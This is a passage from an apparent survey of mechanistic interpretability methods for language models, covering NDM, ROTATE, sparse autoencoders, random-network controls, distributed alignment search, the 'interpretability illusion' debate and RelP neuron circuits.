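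They then applied it to the residual stream of GPT-2 small, using two tasks whose mechanisms earlier researchers had worked out. For each of five pieces of information, such as the identity of the previous token, they replaced one block's activations with those from an input where that information differed, and measured the effect on the output. If a single block holds the information, it should account for most of the total effect. They measured how unevenly the effect was spread across blocks with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all blocks have equal effects and close to 1 when one block dominates, and considered anything above 0.6 satisfactory.

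| Method of dividing the space | Average Gini coefficient |
|---|---|
| Original residual-stream axes | 0.21 |
| Random rotation | 0.21 |
| Principal components, in two different orders | 0.38 and 0.32 |
| Clusters of SAE directions | 0.56 |
| NDM | 0.71 |

Here, blocks of the original coordinates did no better than blocks of randomly rotated ones. This is consistent with the small preference for single residual-stream coordinates that de Varda and colleagues found, since a block could mix unrelated coordinates even if each coordinate had some meaning.

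NDM's advantage over SAE clusters is less certain than it appears from the averages. The researchers tuned NDM's settings on these same tests, and every other method had to use NDM's block sizes. SAE clusters also scored higher than NDM on the two tests that concerned the sentence's subject in a later layer, before the scores were adjusted for block size or variance.

The NDM subspaces were often easy to interpret. In one layer, separate subspaces tracked the current token, the previous token, the position in the text and the topic. In two larger models, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Gemma-2-2B, some subspaces mainly affected answers from stored knowledge, and others mainly affected answers copied from the prompt.

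However, NDM may be too coarse to find sentiment. The initial blocks had at least 32 dimensions, and Huang and Hahn think a model probably keeps variables with few values, such as sentiment, in much smaller subspaces. A researcher might find a 32-dimensional block that contains sentiment and still need labels to find the sentiment direction inside it.

### ROTATE: breaking up a neuron's weights

Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026), in *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, start from a single MLP neuron and search its weights instead of a layer's activations. In the models they study, an MLP neuron has two sets of input weights. If **x** is the normalised residual stream, the neuron's activation is

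σ(**w**_gate·**x**) × (**w**_in·**x**),

where σ is a nonlinear function. The first factor largely controls whether the neuron fires, and the second sets the sign. A third set of weights, **w**_out, determines what the neuron adds to the residual stream. Each set is a direction in the residual stream, and the method, ROTATE, breaks it into several directions that the researchers call vocabulary channels.

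The search uses the unembedding matrix U, which converts the final residual stream into a score for every token. Multiplying a weight vector by U shows which tokens' scores it raises most. Avrahamy and colleagues expect a direction with one meaning to affect a few related tokens strongly and the rest very little, which gives the scores high kurtosis. For example, a direction that raises the scores of 50 out of 256,000 tokens equally and leaves the others unchanged has an excess kurtosis of about 5,100, while one that raises two such sets has about half that.

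Unlike the kurtosis of the residual stream's coordinates, this measure does not depend on the choice of axes.

Two observations support the use of kurtosis. Earlier work had identified MLP neurons that each promote one clear concept in two 7-billion-parameter models. The median kurtosis of these neurons was at the 90th percentile of random neurons from the same layers in one model and at the 95th in the other. In a third model, the median kurtosis was near zero before training and rose sharply soon after it began.

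ROTATE works as follows:

1. Choose one of the neuron's weight vectors, **w**.
2. Draw a random vector **h** and use it to build the matrix R = I − 2**hh**ᵀ/‖**h**‖², where I is the identity matrix. Strictly, R is a reflection, not a rotation.
3. Compute the candidate channel **v** = **w**R and its token scores **z** = **v**U.
4. Adjust **h** by gradient descent to minimise −λ log(1 + kurt(**z**)) + 1 − cos(**w**, **v**). This rewards high kurtosis and penalises channels that point away from the neuron's weights.
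5. Save the channel. Then mask the tokens whose scores are several standard deviations from the average, so that the next search can't rely on them.
6. Repeat with a new random **h**, for up to 50 channels.

One reflection can turn **w** into any other vector of the same length, so only the cosine term keeps a channel close to the neuron. This explains why two reflections, which together make a true rotation, gave nearly the same results as one.

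Masking matters much more, because without it nearly every search found the same channel again. After 20 searches on neurons from Gemma-2-2B, the channels left 81% of the weight vector's length unexplained without masking and 22% with it. Subtracting each channel from the weights before the next search, as many versions of ICA do, also worked less well than masking. Four complete runs from different random starts found similar channels, with an average cosine of 0.9 between matched pairs.

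In the gate weights of one neuron in layer 18 of Gemma-2-2B, the method finds one channel for "negative" and another for "until". The neuron's activation is positive on technical text about negation and polarity, such as comparisons in code, and negative on phrases such as "it wasn't until 1817". Anyone who looked only at the highest activations would miss the "until" pattern.

### How well the channels describe a neuron

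Avrahamy and colleagues tested 100 neurons in each of four layers. A language model first described each channel from its top tokens and from texts that activated it. To measure faithfulness, they prompted a model to write 40 texts that matched the description and 40 that did not, and a channel passed if the matching texts activated the neuron significantly more than the others. To measure completeness, they took texts that strongly activated the neuron and asked a judge model to pick the relevant channel's description from five options. The SAE baseline used the SAE directions most closely aligned with the neuron's weights, and the table shows results for the better of two ways of describing them.

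| Measure | Llama-3.1-8B, layer 18 | Llama-3.1-8B, layer 22 | Gemma-2-2B, layer 4 | Gemma-2-2B, layer 18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness, ROTATE | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.46 | 0.47 |
| Faithfulness, SAE | 0.49 | 0.46 | 0.34 | 0.37 |
| Faithfulness, random | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.24 |
| Completeness, ROTATE | 0.55 | 0.49 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| Completeness, SAE | 0.44 | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.49 |
| Completeness, random | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

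ROTATE did best in every layer, though in Gemma more than half of its channels failed the faithfulness test. The comparison favours ROTATE somewhat, because it ran 50 searches for each weight vector while the baseline used 15 SAE directions. These SAEs were also designed to reconstruct activations, not to explain a neuron's weights.

FastICA, a common ICA algorithm, scored about the same as chance, with 0.25 for faithfulness and 0.18 for completeness. But the researchers ran it on the embeddings of tokens related to the neuron, so this result is only weak evidence about how ICA would do on a layer's activations.

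They also removed individual channels from the weights. When they removed the channel most aligned with an input, the neuron's activation on that input fell towards zero, while removing other channels hardly changed it. Part of this difference comes from how the channel was chosen, since the channel most aligned with an input is most likely to contribute to the activation. The output weights provide a more independent check. They inserted these weights into the model's input and recorded the words it generated. Removing a channel cut the frequency of its own top tokens by 87% to 90%, while removing a different channel raised it by 14% to 24% on average.

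Finally, they combined each neuron's channels into one description and compared it with descriptions from two other methods. A judge model read a text that activated the neuron and chose the better explanation. It judged each pair in both orders, and a method won only if both judgements agreed. The test covered 150 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B.

One rival, MaxAct++, writes several descriptions from a neuron's top examples and keeps the one that best predicts its activations. On texts ranked 100th to 500th by activation, ROTATE won 63% to 69% of comparisons against it. The other rival combines top examples with the tokens that the neuron's weights favour. It nearly tied with ROTATE on the top 100 texts but did worse on those ranked lower. This makes sense because descriptions based on top examples should be most accurate for the highest-ranked texts.

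ROTATE's descriptions may also win comparisons because they cover more topics. In one comparison that ROTATE won, the text was C++ code, and ROTATE's description listed sleep, dreaming, restarting, bursting, hanging and code that filters arrays. The rival description mentioned sleep and common function words. A long list is more likely to include something relevant to any given text, so a fairer test would also check whether the description excludes texts that don't activate the neuron.

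Even a perfect score would not show that the neuron is a natural unit. ROTATE can break up any vector in the residual stream, and a random vector might also yield readable channels because the unembedding matrix places related tokens near one another. Running the procedure on random vectors of the same length would show how much of the result depends on the neuron's learned weights. Avrahamy and colleagues acknowledge that the method can't find functions unrelated to the vocabulary, such as tracking position.

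### SAE features against neurons

In 2023, researchers used automated scores to compare several kinds of direction in Pythia-70M. GPT-4 wrote explanations of the directions, and GPT-3.5 used them to predict activations. The score was the correlation between the predicted and actual activations.

In an MLP layer, SAE directions scored higher for interpretability than neurons and random directions. PCA and ICA directions did no better than neurons overall, although about the first 30 of 2,048 principal components were highly interpretable. The SAE's learned threshold, which removes weak activations, did not fully explain its advantage. Adding a threshold to neurons or random directions raised their scores little, if at all, and SAE directions still did better without theirs.

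In the residual stream, SAE directions scored better than the original coordinates when the researchers scored strongly activating passages and random passages separately. When the two kinds of passage were mixed, the original coordinates seemed to do as well as SAE directions and better than random directions. Some coordinates stayed high throughout a passage full of numbers, for example, so an explanation such as "numbers" could distinguish the two kinds of passage without predicting any variation within them. Similarly, a neuron that correlates with sentiment across reviews could have no relationship to how sentiment changes within a review.

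Templeton and colleagues made the comparison on a much larger scale. They trained three SAEs on the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model from Anthropic. The SAEs had about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million learned directions, which they call features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token, and many of those seemed to track specific ideas. One responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in images, and another responded to many kinds of error in code but not to spelling mistakes in ordinary English.

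They also checked whether the SAE had just rediscovered neurons. For a random sample of features from the smallest SAE, they computed each feature's correlation with every MLP neuron in all earlier layers. For 82% of these features, even the best-matching neuron had a correlation of 0.3 or less. They inspected some of the pairs by hand and found almost no similarity in meaning. Single residual-stream coordinates did not correlate strongly with the features either.

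So most of these features are not copies of individual neurons, though a neuron can still contribute to a feature it correlates with only weakly. If a neuron responds equally to ten independent features of equal variance, it correlates with each at 0.32. The sum of many such neurons could recover one of the features accurately, as with the three neurons for "social security".

The researchers used an automated method to score how interpretable 100 random features and 100 random neurons were. The features scored significantly higher on average. The researchers also inspected 50 of each by hand and reached the same conclusion, finding that the neurons typically responded in several unrelated contexts. This is good evidence that SAE features are easier to describe than neurons, at least in this model. It doesn't show that the model learned those features, because a search can also find interpretable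 directions in a network that has learned nothing.

### The same search on an untrained network

*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* tests this possibility by comparing SAEs on trained Pythia models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and three randomised versions of each. One version used the model's weights from before training. Another replaced the trained weights with random numbers of the same mean and variance, and the third did the same but kept the trained embeddings. The study scored 100 features from each SAE by asking a language model whether marked tokens matched the feature's explanation.

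Like the explanation scores, several measures of how well the SAEs reconstructed the activations were often similar for trained and random models. The gap in explanation scores narrowed as model size increased. As a further control, the researchers replaced every token's embedding in the trained model with fresh random noise, so the same word had a different embedding each time it appeared. Explanation scores then fell almost to chance.

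The readable features in that control may come from sparse structure in the text. A random network still gives a token a similar starting point each time it appears, and most tokens are rare, so the activations keep some of that structure. An SAE can turn this into a feature for "terrible" even though the network has learned nothing about language. The study also considers whether random layers might make activations sparser than their inputs, but it does not determine the cause.

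The trained and random models did differ on one measure, how widely each feature's strongest activations were spread over different tokens. Features in trained models responded to a wider range of tokens in later layers, while those in random models tended to respond to one or a few tokens at every depth.

The study therefore recommends routine comparisons with randomised networks and measures of how abstract a feature is. For a sentiment feature, a researcher could train a second SAE with the same settings on a copy of the model with random weights, then choose the best sentiment feature from each SAE. A feature that responds to the word "terrible" would correlate with the ratings in both models. To show that the trained network had learned something about sentiment, the researcher should check that its feature also works on negative reviews that share no obvious words, such as "I want my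 two hours back", and works better on them than the random network's best feature. ROTATE, NDM and other searches need the same kind of control, because they also choose the best directions from a very large number of possibilities.

### Features that do not add up to the activations

PCA, ICA and SAEs all describe a layer's activations as a sum of directions, but the features that later layers use may not add up to those activations.

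In the four-review example, one later neuron might respond to sentiment, another to formality, and a third only to formal praise. All three would be features, but the activations for formal praise already equal the sentiment direction plus the formality direction, so adding a formal-praise direction would count the same activity twice. SAE training therefore favors leaving out either the general features or the specific one, even if the network uses both.

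The activations can also contain variance that later layers ignore, as they did in the modular addition models, and an SAE has to use some of its directions to reconstruct it. A feature with a strong effect on the output may have so little variance that leaving it out barely increases the reconstruction error. The SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations, which leaves up to 35% unexplained, and these percentages don't measure how important the unexplained part was to the model.

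Curved structure is another problem for these methods. In GPT-2 small, the token's position explained about 97% of the variance along the first four LIB directions. One direction marked the first token, another rose steadily along the text, and the other two followed waves that, combined with the steady rise, trace a helix. Position determines the values along all four directions, so they aren't separate features. Similarly, the modular addition models need two waves for each frequency. These place the numbers around a circle, and no pair of perpendicular axes through that circle is more natural than any other.

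Such a structure could also produce a correlation of 0.6. Suppose a layer represents the time of day as a point on a circle, with all hours equally common. The best direction in the circle's plane has a correlation of 0.78 with the hour, and a direction 40 degrees away from it has a correlation of 0.6. The two coordinates together determine the hour exactly, but no linear probe on the plane can recover it, because every direction gives the same reading at two different times.

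A researcher who finds a neuron with a 0.6 correlation with sentiment can test whether a single direction captures everything that a small subspace of the layer contains about sentiment. The test is to fit a linear probe and a nonlinear model to the same few directions, then compare how well they predict the ratings of new reviews. If the nonlinear model does much better, no single direction in that subspace captures all of its information about sentiment.

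## Tests that intervene on neurons and directions

A network can carry information it never uses. Suppose the two-neuron layer from the table of reviews feeds a final step that computes 0.6 × neuron 1 + 0.8 × neuron 2 and labels the review positive if the result is above zero. A probe could read formality perfectly from the layer, and neuron 1 correlates with formality at −0.8, but formality has no effect on the label. To find out which properties the final step uses, a researcher has to change the activations and see how the output changes.

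In language models, too, activations that correlate strongly with a concept can have little or no effect on the model's predictions, even in tasks that use the concept. Huang and colleagues found this in a study of descriptions that GPT-4 wrote for neurons in GPT-2 XL. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) cite the study in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*.

### Ablation and swapping

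Ablation removes a component's contribution, usually by setting its activation to zero or to its average over many inputs. In the two-neuron layer, both averages are zero. Ablating neuron 2 makes the final step mislabel two of the four reviews. Ablating neuron 1 leaves all four labels correct, even though the final step gives it a weight of 0.6. Only the scores behind the labels change, with the score for casual praise falling from 1 to 0.16. A researcher who recorded only the labels would wrongly conclude that the network doesn't use neuron 1.

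Ablation also works on directions. Subtracting each review's reading along (0.6, 0.8) brings every score to zero, while doing the same along the formality direction leaves the scores unchanged. It can target part of a neuron too, as when Avrahamy and colleagues removed single channels from a neuron's weights.

But ablation shows only that the output depends on a component, not what information the component supplies. To test this more directly, researchers run the network on a base input and a source input, copy one component's value from the source run into the base run, and let the later layers continue. They call this an interchange intervention or activation patching. If the component carries sentiment, copying its value from a positive review into the run on a complaint should make the network label the complaint positive.

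To swap the reading along a direction **v** of length 1, the researcher computes

**h**_new = **h**_base + (**v**·**h**_source − **v**·**h**_base)**v**,

which leaves the readings along all perpendicular directions unchanged. The four reviews give eight base-source pairs with opposite sentiment. In each of these, swapping sentiment should reverse the label.

| What the researcher swaps | Correlation with sentiment | Labels that reverse |
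|---|---|---|
| Neuron 1 | 0.6 | 2 of 8 |
| Neuron 2 | 0.8 | 6 of 8 |
| Reading along (0.6, 0.8) | 1 | 8 of 8 |
| Reading along (−0.8, 0.6) | 0 | 0 of 8 |

Neuron 2 fails on the pair of casual praise and a formal complaint because its values on those two reviews, 0.2 and −0.2, are almost the same. Neither neuron passes the whole test, but one coordinate of the rotated layer does.

### Distributed alignment search

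The example assumes that the researcher already knows which direction to swap. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, introduced distributed alignment search (DAS) to find it. The method starts from a causal hypothesis, which is a simple algorithm with named intermediate variables that the network might be computing. It then works as follows:

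1. Choose a layer, and decide how many rotated coordinates to assign to each variable.
2. Run the network on a base input and a source input, and multiply both sets of activations by an orthogonal matrix R.
3. Replace the chosen coordinates in the base run with those from the source run, then rotate back with Rᵀ.
4. Let the network continue from the altered activations.
5. Work out what the algorithm would output on the base input if the variable had the value it takes on the source input.
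6. Adjust R by gradient descent to bring the network's output closer to the algorithm's, keeping the network's own weights fixed. Repeat over many pairs.

If P is a matrix that keeps the chosen coordinates and sets the others to zero, steps 2 and 3 compute

**h**_new = Rᵀ[(I − P)R**h**_base + PR**h**_source].

The score is the interchange accuracy, the share of swaps after which the network gives the output that the algorithm predicts. Some coordinates may belong to no variable. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes DAS with an extra subspace for activity that doesn't affect the behaviour. In the original method, the researcher has to choose the number of coordinates by trial and error, but a later version in *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) learns it during training.

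Geiger and colleagues illustrate the method with a network that outputs "true" only when both of its inputs are 1. Its two neurons hold the inputs after a 20-degree rotation, and the network outputs "true" if the neurons' values sum to more than 1.8. If all four input pairs are equally common, neuron 1 has a correlation of 0.94 with the first input, so it looks like a good match. If the base input is (0, 1) and the source is (1, 1), giving the base run the source's first input should produce "true". Swapping in neuron 1's value from the source instead gives a sum of 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, which is below the threshold, so the network outputs "false". Rotating the activations back by 20 degrees makes each coordinate equal to one of the inputs, and every swap then succeeds.

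Neuron 1 fails on only this one of the 16 possible base-source pairs, so its interchange accuracy is 94%. The baseline is high, though, because a network that always answered "false" would be right on 12 of the 16 pairs, or 75%.

In their main experiment, Geiger and colleagues trained a small ReLU network on a task with four objects. The correct answer was "true" if the first two objects matched and the last two matched, or if neither pair did. They hypothesized that the network first works out whether each pair matches and then compares the answers. In the first layer of a 16-neuron network, swapping rotated coordinates reached an interchange accuracy of 1.00, while swapping groups of original neurons reached at most 0.73, where 0.5 is chance.

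DAS did not confirm every hypothesis. When the proposed variable was the identity of the first object, accuracy stayed between 0.49 and 0.55. This search could rotate the axes as freely as the successful one, so that freedom alone can't explain the earlier success. However, the scores were measured on the training pairs, and each is the best of three attempts.

The second experiment used BERT, fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence implies another. The sentences in each pair differed by one word, as in "taxi" and "car", and some contained a negation. DAS found rotated coordinates in the ninth layer for two variables, whether the first word implies the second and whether there is a negation. Swapping these coordinates gave an accuracy of 1.00, while the closest alignment with the original residual-stream coordinates scored 0.51. Geiger and colleagues also tried many groups of neighbouring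 neurons in both experiments, but the paper prints the same nine scores for both, so one set is probably a copying error.

A subspace can score perfectly on a swap test and still be labeled with the wrong property. Geiger and colleagues applied a second rotation inside the coordinates that seemed to represent whether one word implies another. Part of that subspace held the identity of the first word, with accuracies of 0.97 to 0.98, and they concluded that the subspace stored the two words instead of the relation between them. In the small network, the same analysis could not split the coordinates for "the first pair matches" into the objects' identities. Similarly, a direction that passes a swap test for sentiment might represent sentiment itself or several narrower properties that together determine it.

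DAS can also succeed too easily in a wide layer. Geiger and colleagues ran it on networks with random weights, which performed at chance on the matching task. In small networks, no rotation gave control over the output. But once the hidden layer was orders of magnitude wider than the 16-number input, DAS increasingly found coordinates that could push the output in the required direction. The researchers take this as evidence that DAS can't create behaviour from nothing, since it needs a lot of random structure to search. Layers in language models are wide, so a randomised network is a useful control here too.

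### Directions that work through an unused pathway

A learned direction can change the output in the predicted way even if the network doesn't normally use it. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show how with a linear network that copies a number *x* through three hidden units:

**h** = (*x*, 0, *x*),  *y* = 2*h*₂ + *h*₃.

The first unit correlates perfectly with the input but has no effect on the output. The second is dormant, meaning it would affect the output if it varied, but it never does. The third carries the signal from the input to the output.

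Suppose the base input is 1 and the source input is 5. Swapping the third unit changes the output from 1 to 5, as it should. Swapping the reading along (1, 1, 0)/√2 has the same effect, even though that direction doesn't include the third unit. The hidden values change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), so the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5.

The swap works because the direction combines a unit that varies between inputs with a unit that affects the output. If the two inputs differ by *δ* along the first unit, their readings along the combined direction differ by *δ*/√2. Moving the activation that far along the direction changes each unit by *δ*/2. The change in the first unit has no effect, but the dormant second unit now has a value it never takes on real inputs. Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion because the swap seems to locate the pathway that carries *x* when it has actually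 activated a different one.

In GPT-2 small, each MLP has 3,072 neurons, and the down-projection maps their activations to 768 numbers. The activations may therefore vary along at least 2,304 dimensions without affecting anything later in the model.

To look for a real case, Makelov and colleagues used sentences such as "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave a drink to", which the model should complete with "Mary". Earlier work had found that attention heads in layers 7 and 8 pass on which name came first, and that later heads use this to pick the right name. The MLP in layer 8 lies between them but had seemed to contribute little. Makelov and colleagues used DAS to learn one direction in that MLP's activations and another in the residual stream just after it, training each so that intervening on it would make the model behave as if the two names had swapped places.

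They measured how much of the model's preference for the correct name each swap removed, using the difference between the two names' logits (the scores the model converts into probabilities). At 100% removal, the model has no preference on average, and above that it tends to prefer the wrong name. They also counted how often the model's answer changed to the wrong name. All results are for sentences with new names, objects and templates.

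| What the researchers swap | Preference removed | Answers that change |
|---|---|---|
| All MLP activations | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned MLP direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without the part that has no effect | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned residual-stream direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without the part that later name-choosing heads ignore | 127.5% | 63.1% |

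Swapping all the MLP activations slightly strengthened the model's preference for the correct name, but swapping just one direction within them removed nearly half of that preference. Most of this effect disappeared when the researchers left out the part of the direction that the down-projection maps to zero. The residual-stream direction kept most of its effect in the equivalent test. It also had a cosine of 0.78 with the direction the name-choosing heads were most sensitive to, compared with about 0.03 for random directions.

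Makelov and colleagues replaced the MLP's weights with random matrices and still found a direction in its activations that changed the model's behaviour, with a stronger effect than the original direction's. Finding such a direction therefore doesn't depend on anything the layer has learned.

They found the same pattern with facts in the larger GPT-2 XL. Swapping the activation along a learned direction could make the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, but the effect vanished when they removed the part of the direction that the down-projection ignores. They also showed that this kind of swap is closely related to a method for editing facts by making a small change to an MLP's weights. This could explain why earlier researchers could edit facts in layers that didn't seem to store them.

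Makelov and colleagues consider another explanation, that the MLP holds two representations of name order whose effects normally cancel. If so, swapping only one would stop the effects from cancelling. They think this explanation is unlikely, because their results suggest that nearly every MLP between two communicating components would need such a pair.

The residual stream is less vulnerable to the problem because everything earlier layers contribute at a token position has to pass through it. But if a learned direction in an MLP controls sentiment better than a sentiment neuron does, that alone doesn't show that the network uses the direction. The researcher should also swap the whole layer's activations and compare the effects.

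### The reply to the illusion argument

Wu and colleagues, who include the developers of DAS, accept the measurements but reject the word "illusion". They argue that a network's activations usually vary partly along directions that later layers ignore. A direction that accurately describes those activations will then include an ignored part too, so the presence of that part is not a sign of error.

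The point also applies to single neurons. If three-quarters of an MLP's dimensions have no effect, an average neuron's axis has three-quarters of its squared length in those dimensions. The learned direction in GPT-2 small had only about 42% of its squared length there. Removing the part of a neuron's axis that has no effect leaves a direction that mixes many neurons, so the test could reject a neuron that the model uses.

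Wu and colleagues make a similar argument about the three-unit network. The third unit's axis is (0, 0, 1), and its ignored part is (0, −0.4, 0.8), since 2 × (−0.4) + 0.8 = 0. They calculate that a swap along the remaining part, (0, 0.4, 0.2), keeps only 20% of the effect and gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, so the test would reject the unit that carries the signal.

That figure comes from using the remaining part at its reduced length. Makelov and colleagues define the swap for directions of length 1, and rescaling the remaining part to that length makes the output 5 again. Rescaling therefore removes the discrepancy in this network, although Wu and colleagues expect it to make the discrepancy larger. It also removes the discrepancy for the supposedly illusory direction, so the test can't distinguish the two directions. Makelov and colleagues describe the distinction in this network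 as artificial, because rotating the hidden units can exchange the roles of the two directions. They argue that in a real transformer, such a rotation would have to mix the MLP's activations with the residual stream.

The two groups also disagree about how to read the MLP result. Wu and colleagues see an interchange accuracy of 4.2% as a failed search, because GPT-2 small completes over 90% of the sentences correctly. They report accuracies of around 85% for the language model Alpaca in *Interpretability at Scale*, even in situations that differed from the training data. They also object to measuring the share of the preference removed. If a swap lowers the probability of the correct name from 50.5% to 50.25%, it removes about half the model's preference without changing its answer.

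Makelov and colleagues reply to this kind of objection in their original paper. Several components often contribute to one decision, so a component that consistently removes half the preference is important even if it rarely changes the answer alone. For their average sentence, the original odds are about 33 to 1 in favour of the correct name. Halving the logit difference greatly reduces the odds, to about 6 to 1, but doesn't change the answer.

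Wu and colleagues' objection to the experiment on facts is stronger. Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts, such as the locations of the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum, and tested it on the same pair. Many directions could make a model repeat one answer, and we have no reason to expect them to work for other facts. The experiment on names doesn't have this flaw, because it used held-out sentences.

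Wu and colleagues repeated the names experiment and got nearly the same accuracies, about 70% for the residual stream and 4% for the MLP. They also trained DAS on the attention heads in layer 8. Each head alone gave an accuracy of about 0%, including the two that earlier work had identified as important. Those two together gave less than 20%, but leaving either of them out of the full set caused the largest drops. A component can therefore be important to a computation without being able to control it alone, and this may also be true of a sentiment neuron.

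Both groups agree that the MLP contributes little to name order on ordinary inputs. Swapping the entire MLP supports this without depending on how anyone divides up a direction, so it is probably the more useful check.

### Small circuits of MLP neurons

The few directions that DAS finds usually do better than neurons. Arora and colleagues tested whether a few well-chosen neurons could be enough. Their task was subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, where the model has to continue "The secretaries near the cars" with "have" and not "has". The benchmark has four types of sentence, including simple ones such as "The parents" and ones with another noun between the subject and verb. For each type, they used 300 pairs of singular and plural sentences to choose a circuit and 40 new pairs to test it.

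Let *m* be the average difference between the logits of the correct and incorrect verbs. With ablated units fixed at their averages, the circuit's faithfulness is

(*m* with only the circuit intact − *m* with everything ablated) / (*m* for the full model − *m* with everything ablated).

A value of 1 means the circuit alone reproduces the model's preference for the correct verb. To measure completeness, the researchers ablate only the circuit and compute the same ratio. A value of 0 is best, since it means the rest of the model can't do the task on its own.

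The size of the circuit depends on how the researchers choose the neurons. They gave every neuron an attribution score, which estimates its effect on the choice of verb, and kept the highest-scoring ones. They first computed these scores with integrated gradients. This method moves a neuron's activation in small steps from its value on the singular sentence to its value on the plural one (or the reverse), averages the gradient of the verb preference over those steps, and multiplies that average by the total change in activation.

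With these scores, circuits of MLP activations were about 100 times smaller than circuits of MLP outputs, but still somewhat larger than circuits of SAE features. More neurons had extreme scores in the MLP activations than in the MLP outputs, so a small number of them accounted for more of the effect. The top neurons in the activations were spread fairly evenly through the model, while those in the outputs were mostly in the last two layers.

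The researchers then switched to a method called RelP, which simplifies the model before computing gradients. On each input, it holds fixed the attention pattern, the scale used for normalisation and the part of each MLP's activation function that controls how much of the signal passes. Most of the model then behaves linearly, and a neuron's score is its change in activation times the gradient. The MLPs in Llama still multiply two linear functions of their input. For a product *f*(**x**) = (**a**·**x**)(**b**·**x**), the input times the gradient is

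**x**·∇*f* = 2(**a**·**x**)(**b**·**x**) = 2*f*(**x**),

which counts the output twice, so RelP halves the gradient at each such product. These simplifications apply only to the scores. The researchers tested all circuits in the original model.

With RelP, about 200 neurons gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness, matching the SAE features. The model has roughly 459,000 MLP neurons, though a neuron that appears in the circuit at two token positions counts as two. RelP needs only one backward pass to compute its scores, while the researchers used ten for integrated gradients.

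The finding weakens the case for SAEs in this kind of analysis, since neurons need no extra training and leave no reconstruction error. In two Gemma 2 models, circuits built from MLP activations were again about 100 times smaller than those built from MLP outputs. The advantage also held when the researchers chose neurons without using matched pairs of sentences. But a basis can look inefficient because the attribution method picks the wrong units. RelP turned a gap between neurons and SAE features into a tie, so a better method might change the ranking again.

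Arora and colleagues also tested RelP on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (2025), which scores circuit-finding methods on several tasks. For Llama 3.1, RelP's average error was 0.08, tied with the best earlier method, compared with 0.74 for random selection. These circuits consist of attention heads and whole MLPs, so the result supports RelP as an attribution method but doesn't compare neurons with other directions.

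The MLP output has fewer coordinates than the activations, and the down-projection has already discarded some of the variation, so comparing the two is not a random-rotation control either. A closer test would be to rotate the MLP activations at random, apply RelP to the rotated coordinates and count how many of them the circuit needs. Arora and colleagues think the neurons do well because the nonlinear function acts on each one separately. If they are right, the circuits should be much larger after the rotation.

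### What the neurons in a small circuit mean

Some of the neurons that Arora and colleagues found have effects that match a simple description. In a second task, they asked a version of the same model for the capital of the state containing Dallas, which requires it to get from Dallas to Texas and then to Austin. Their method selected 257 neurons. They took 23 with especially meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". They then multiplied each group's activations by a chosen factor, which changed the model's top answer for five of the six groups. Suppressing the "Texas" group, for instance, made the model name the capital of another state.

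Changing the activation of just one neuron from the "say a capital" group made the model name the state instead of its capital on most of 50 such questions. This is much stronger evidence for a label than a correlation is, though the researchers chose the 23 neurons partly because their descriptions fitted the task.

The neurons in the agreement circuits have less clear roles. Arora and colleagues examined a circuit of 500 neurons for sentences such as the one about the secretaries. One neuron is active on plural nouns in several languages, but an automatic description of it mentions words for qualities or categories. Another has positive activations on the English word "it" and negative ones on various Russian nouns and pronouns. A third has negative activations on plural subjects in English and positive ones on what seem to be plural forms of "to be able to" in Spanish and Portuguese. Automatic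 descriptions of other neurons in the circuit mention chemical production, the word "Times" and Chinese names.

A circuit can therefore be small even if most of its neurons respond to several things. Faithfulness measures what the neurons do together on one kind of sentence, and fixed templates hold many other properties constant. In the two-neuron layer, formality is likewise held constant if every review in the test is formal. Neuron 1 is then −0.2 for praise and −1.4 for complaints, and neuron 2 is 1.4 for praise and −0.2 for complaints, so each correlates perfectly with sentiment. Both correlations are also perfect if every review is casual. They fall to 0.6 and 0.8 only when the test includes both kinds of review.
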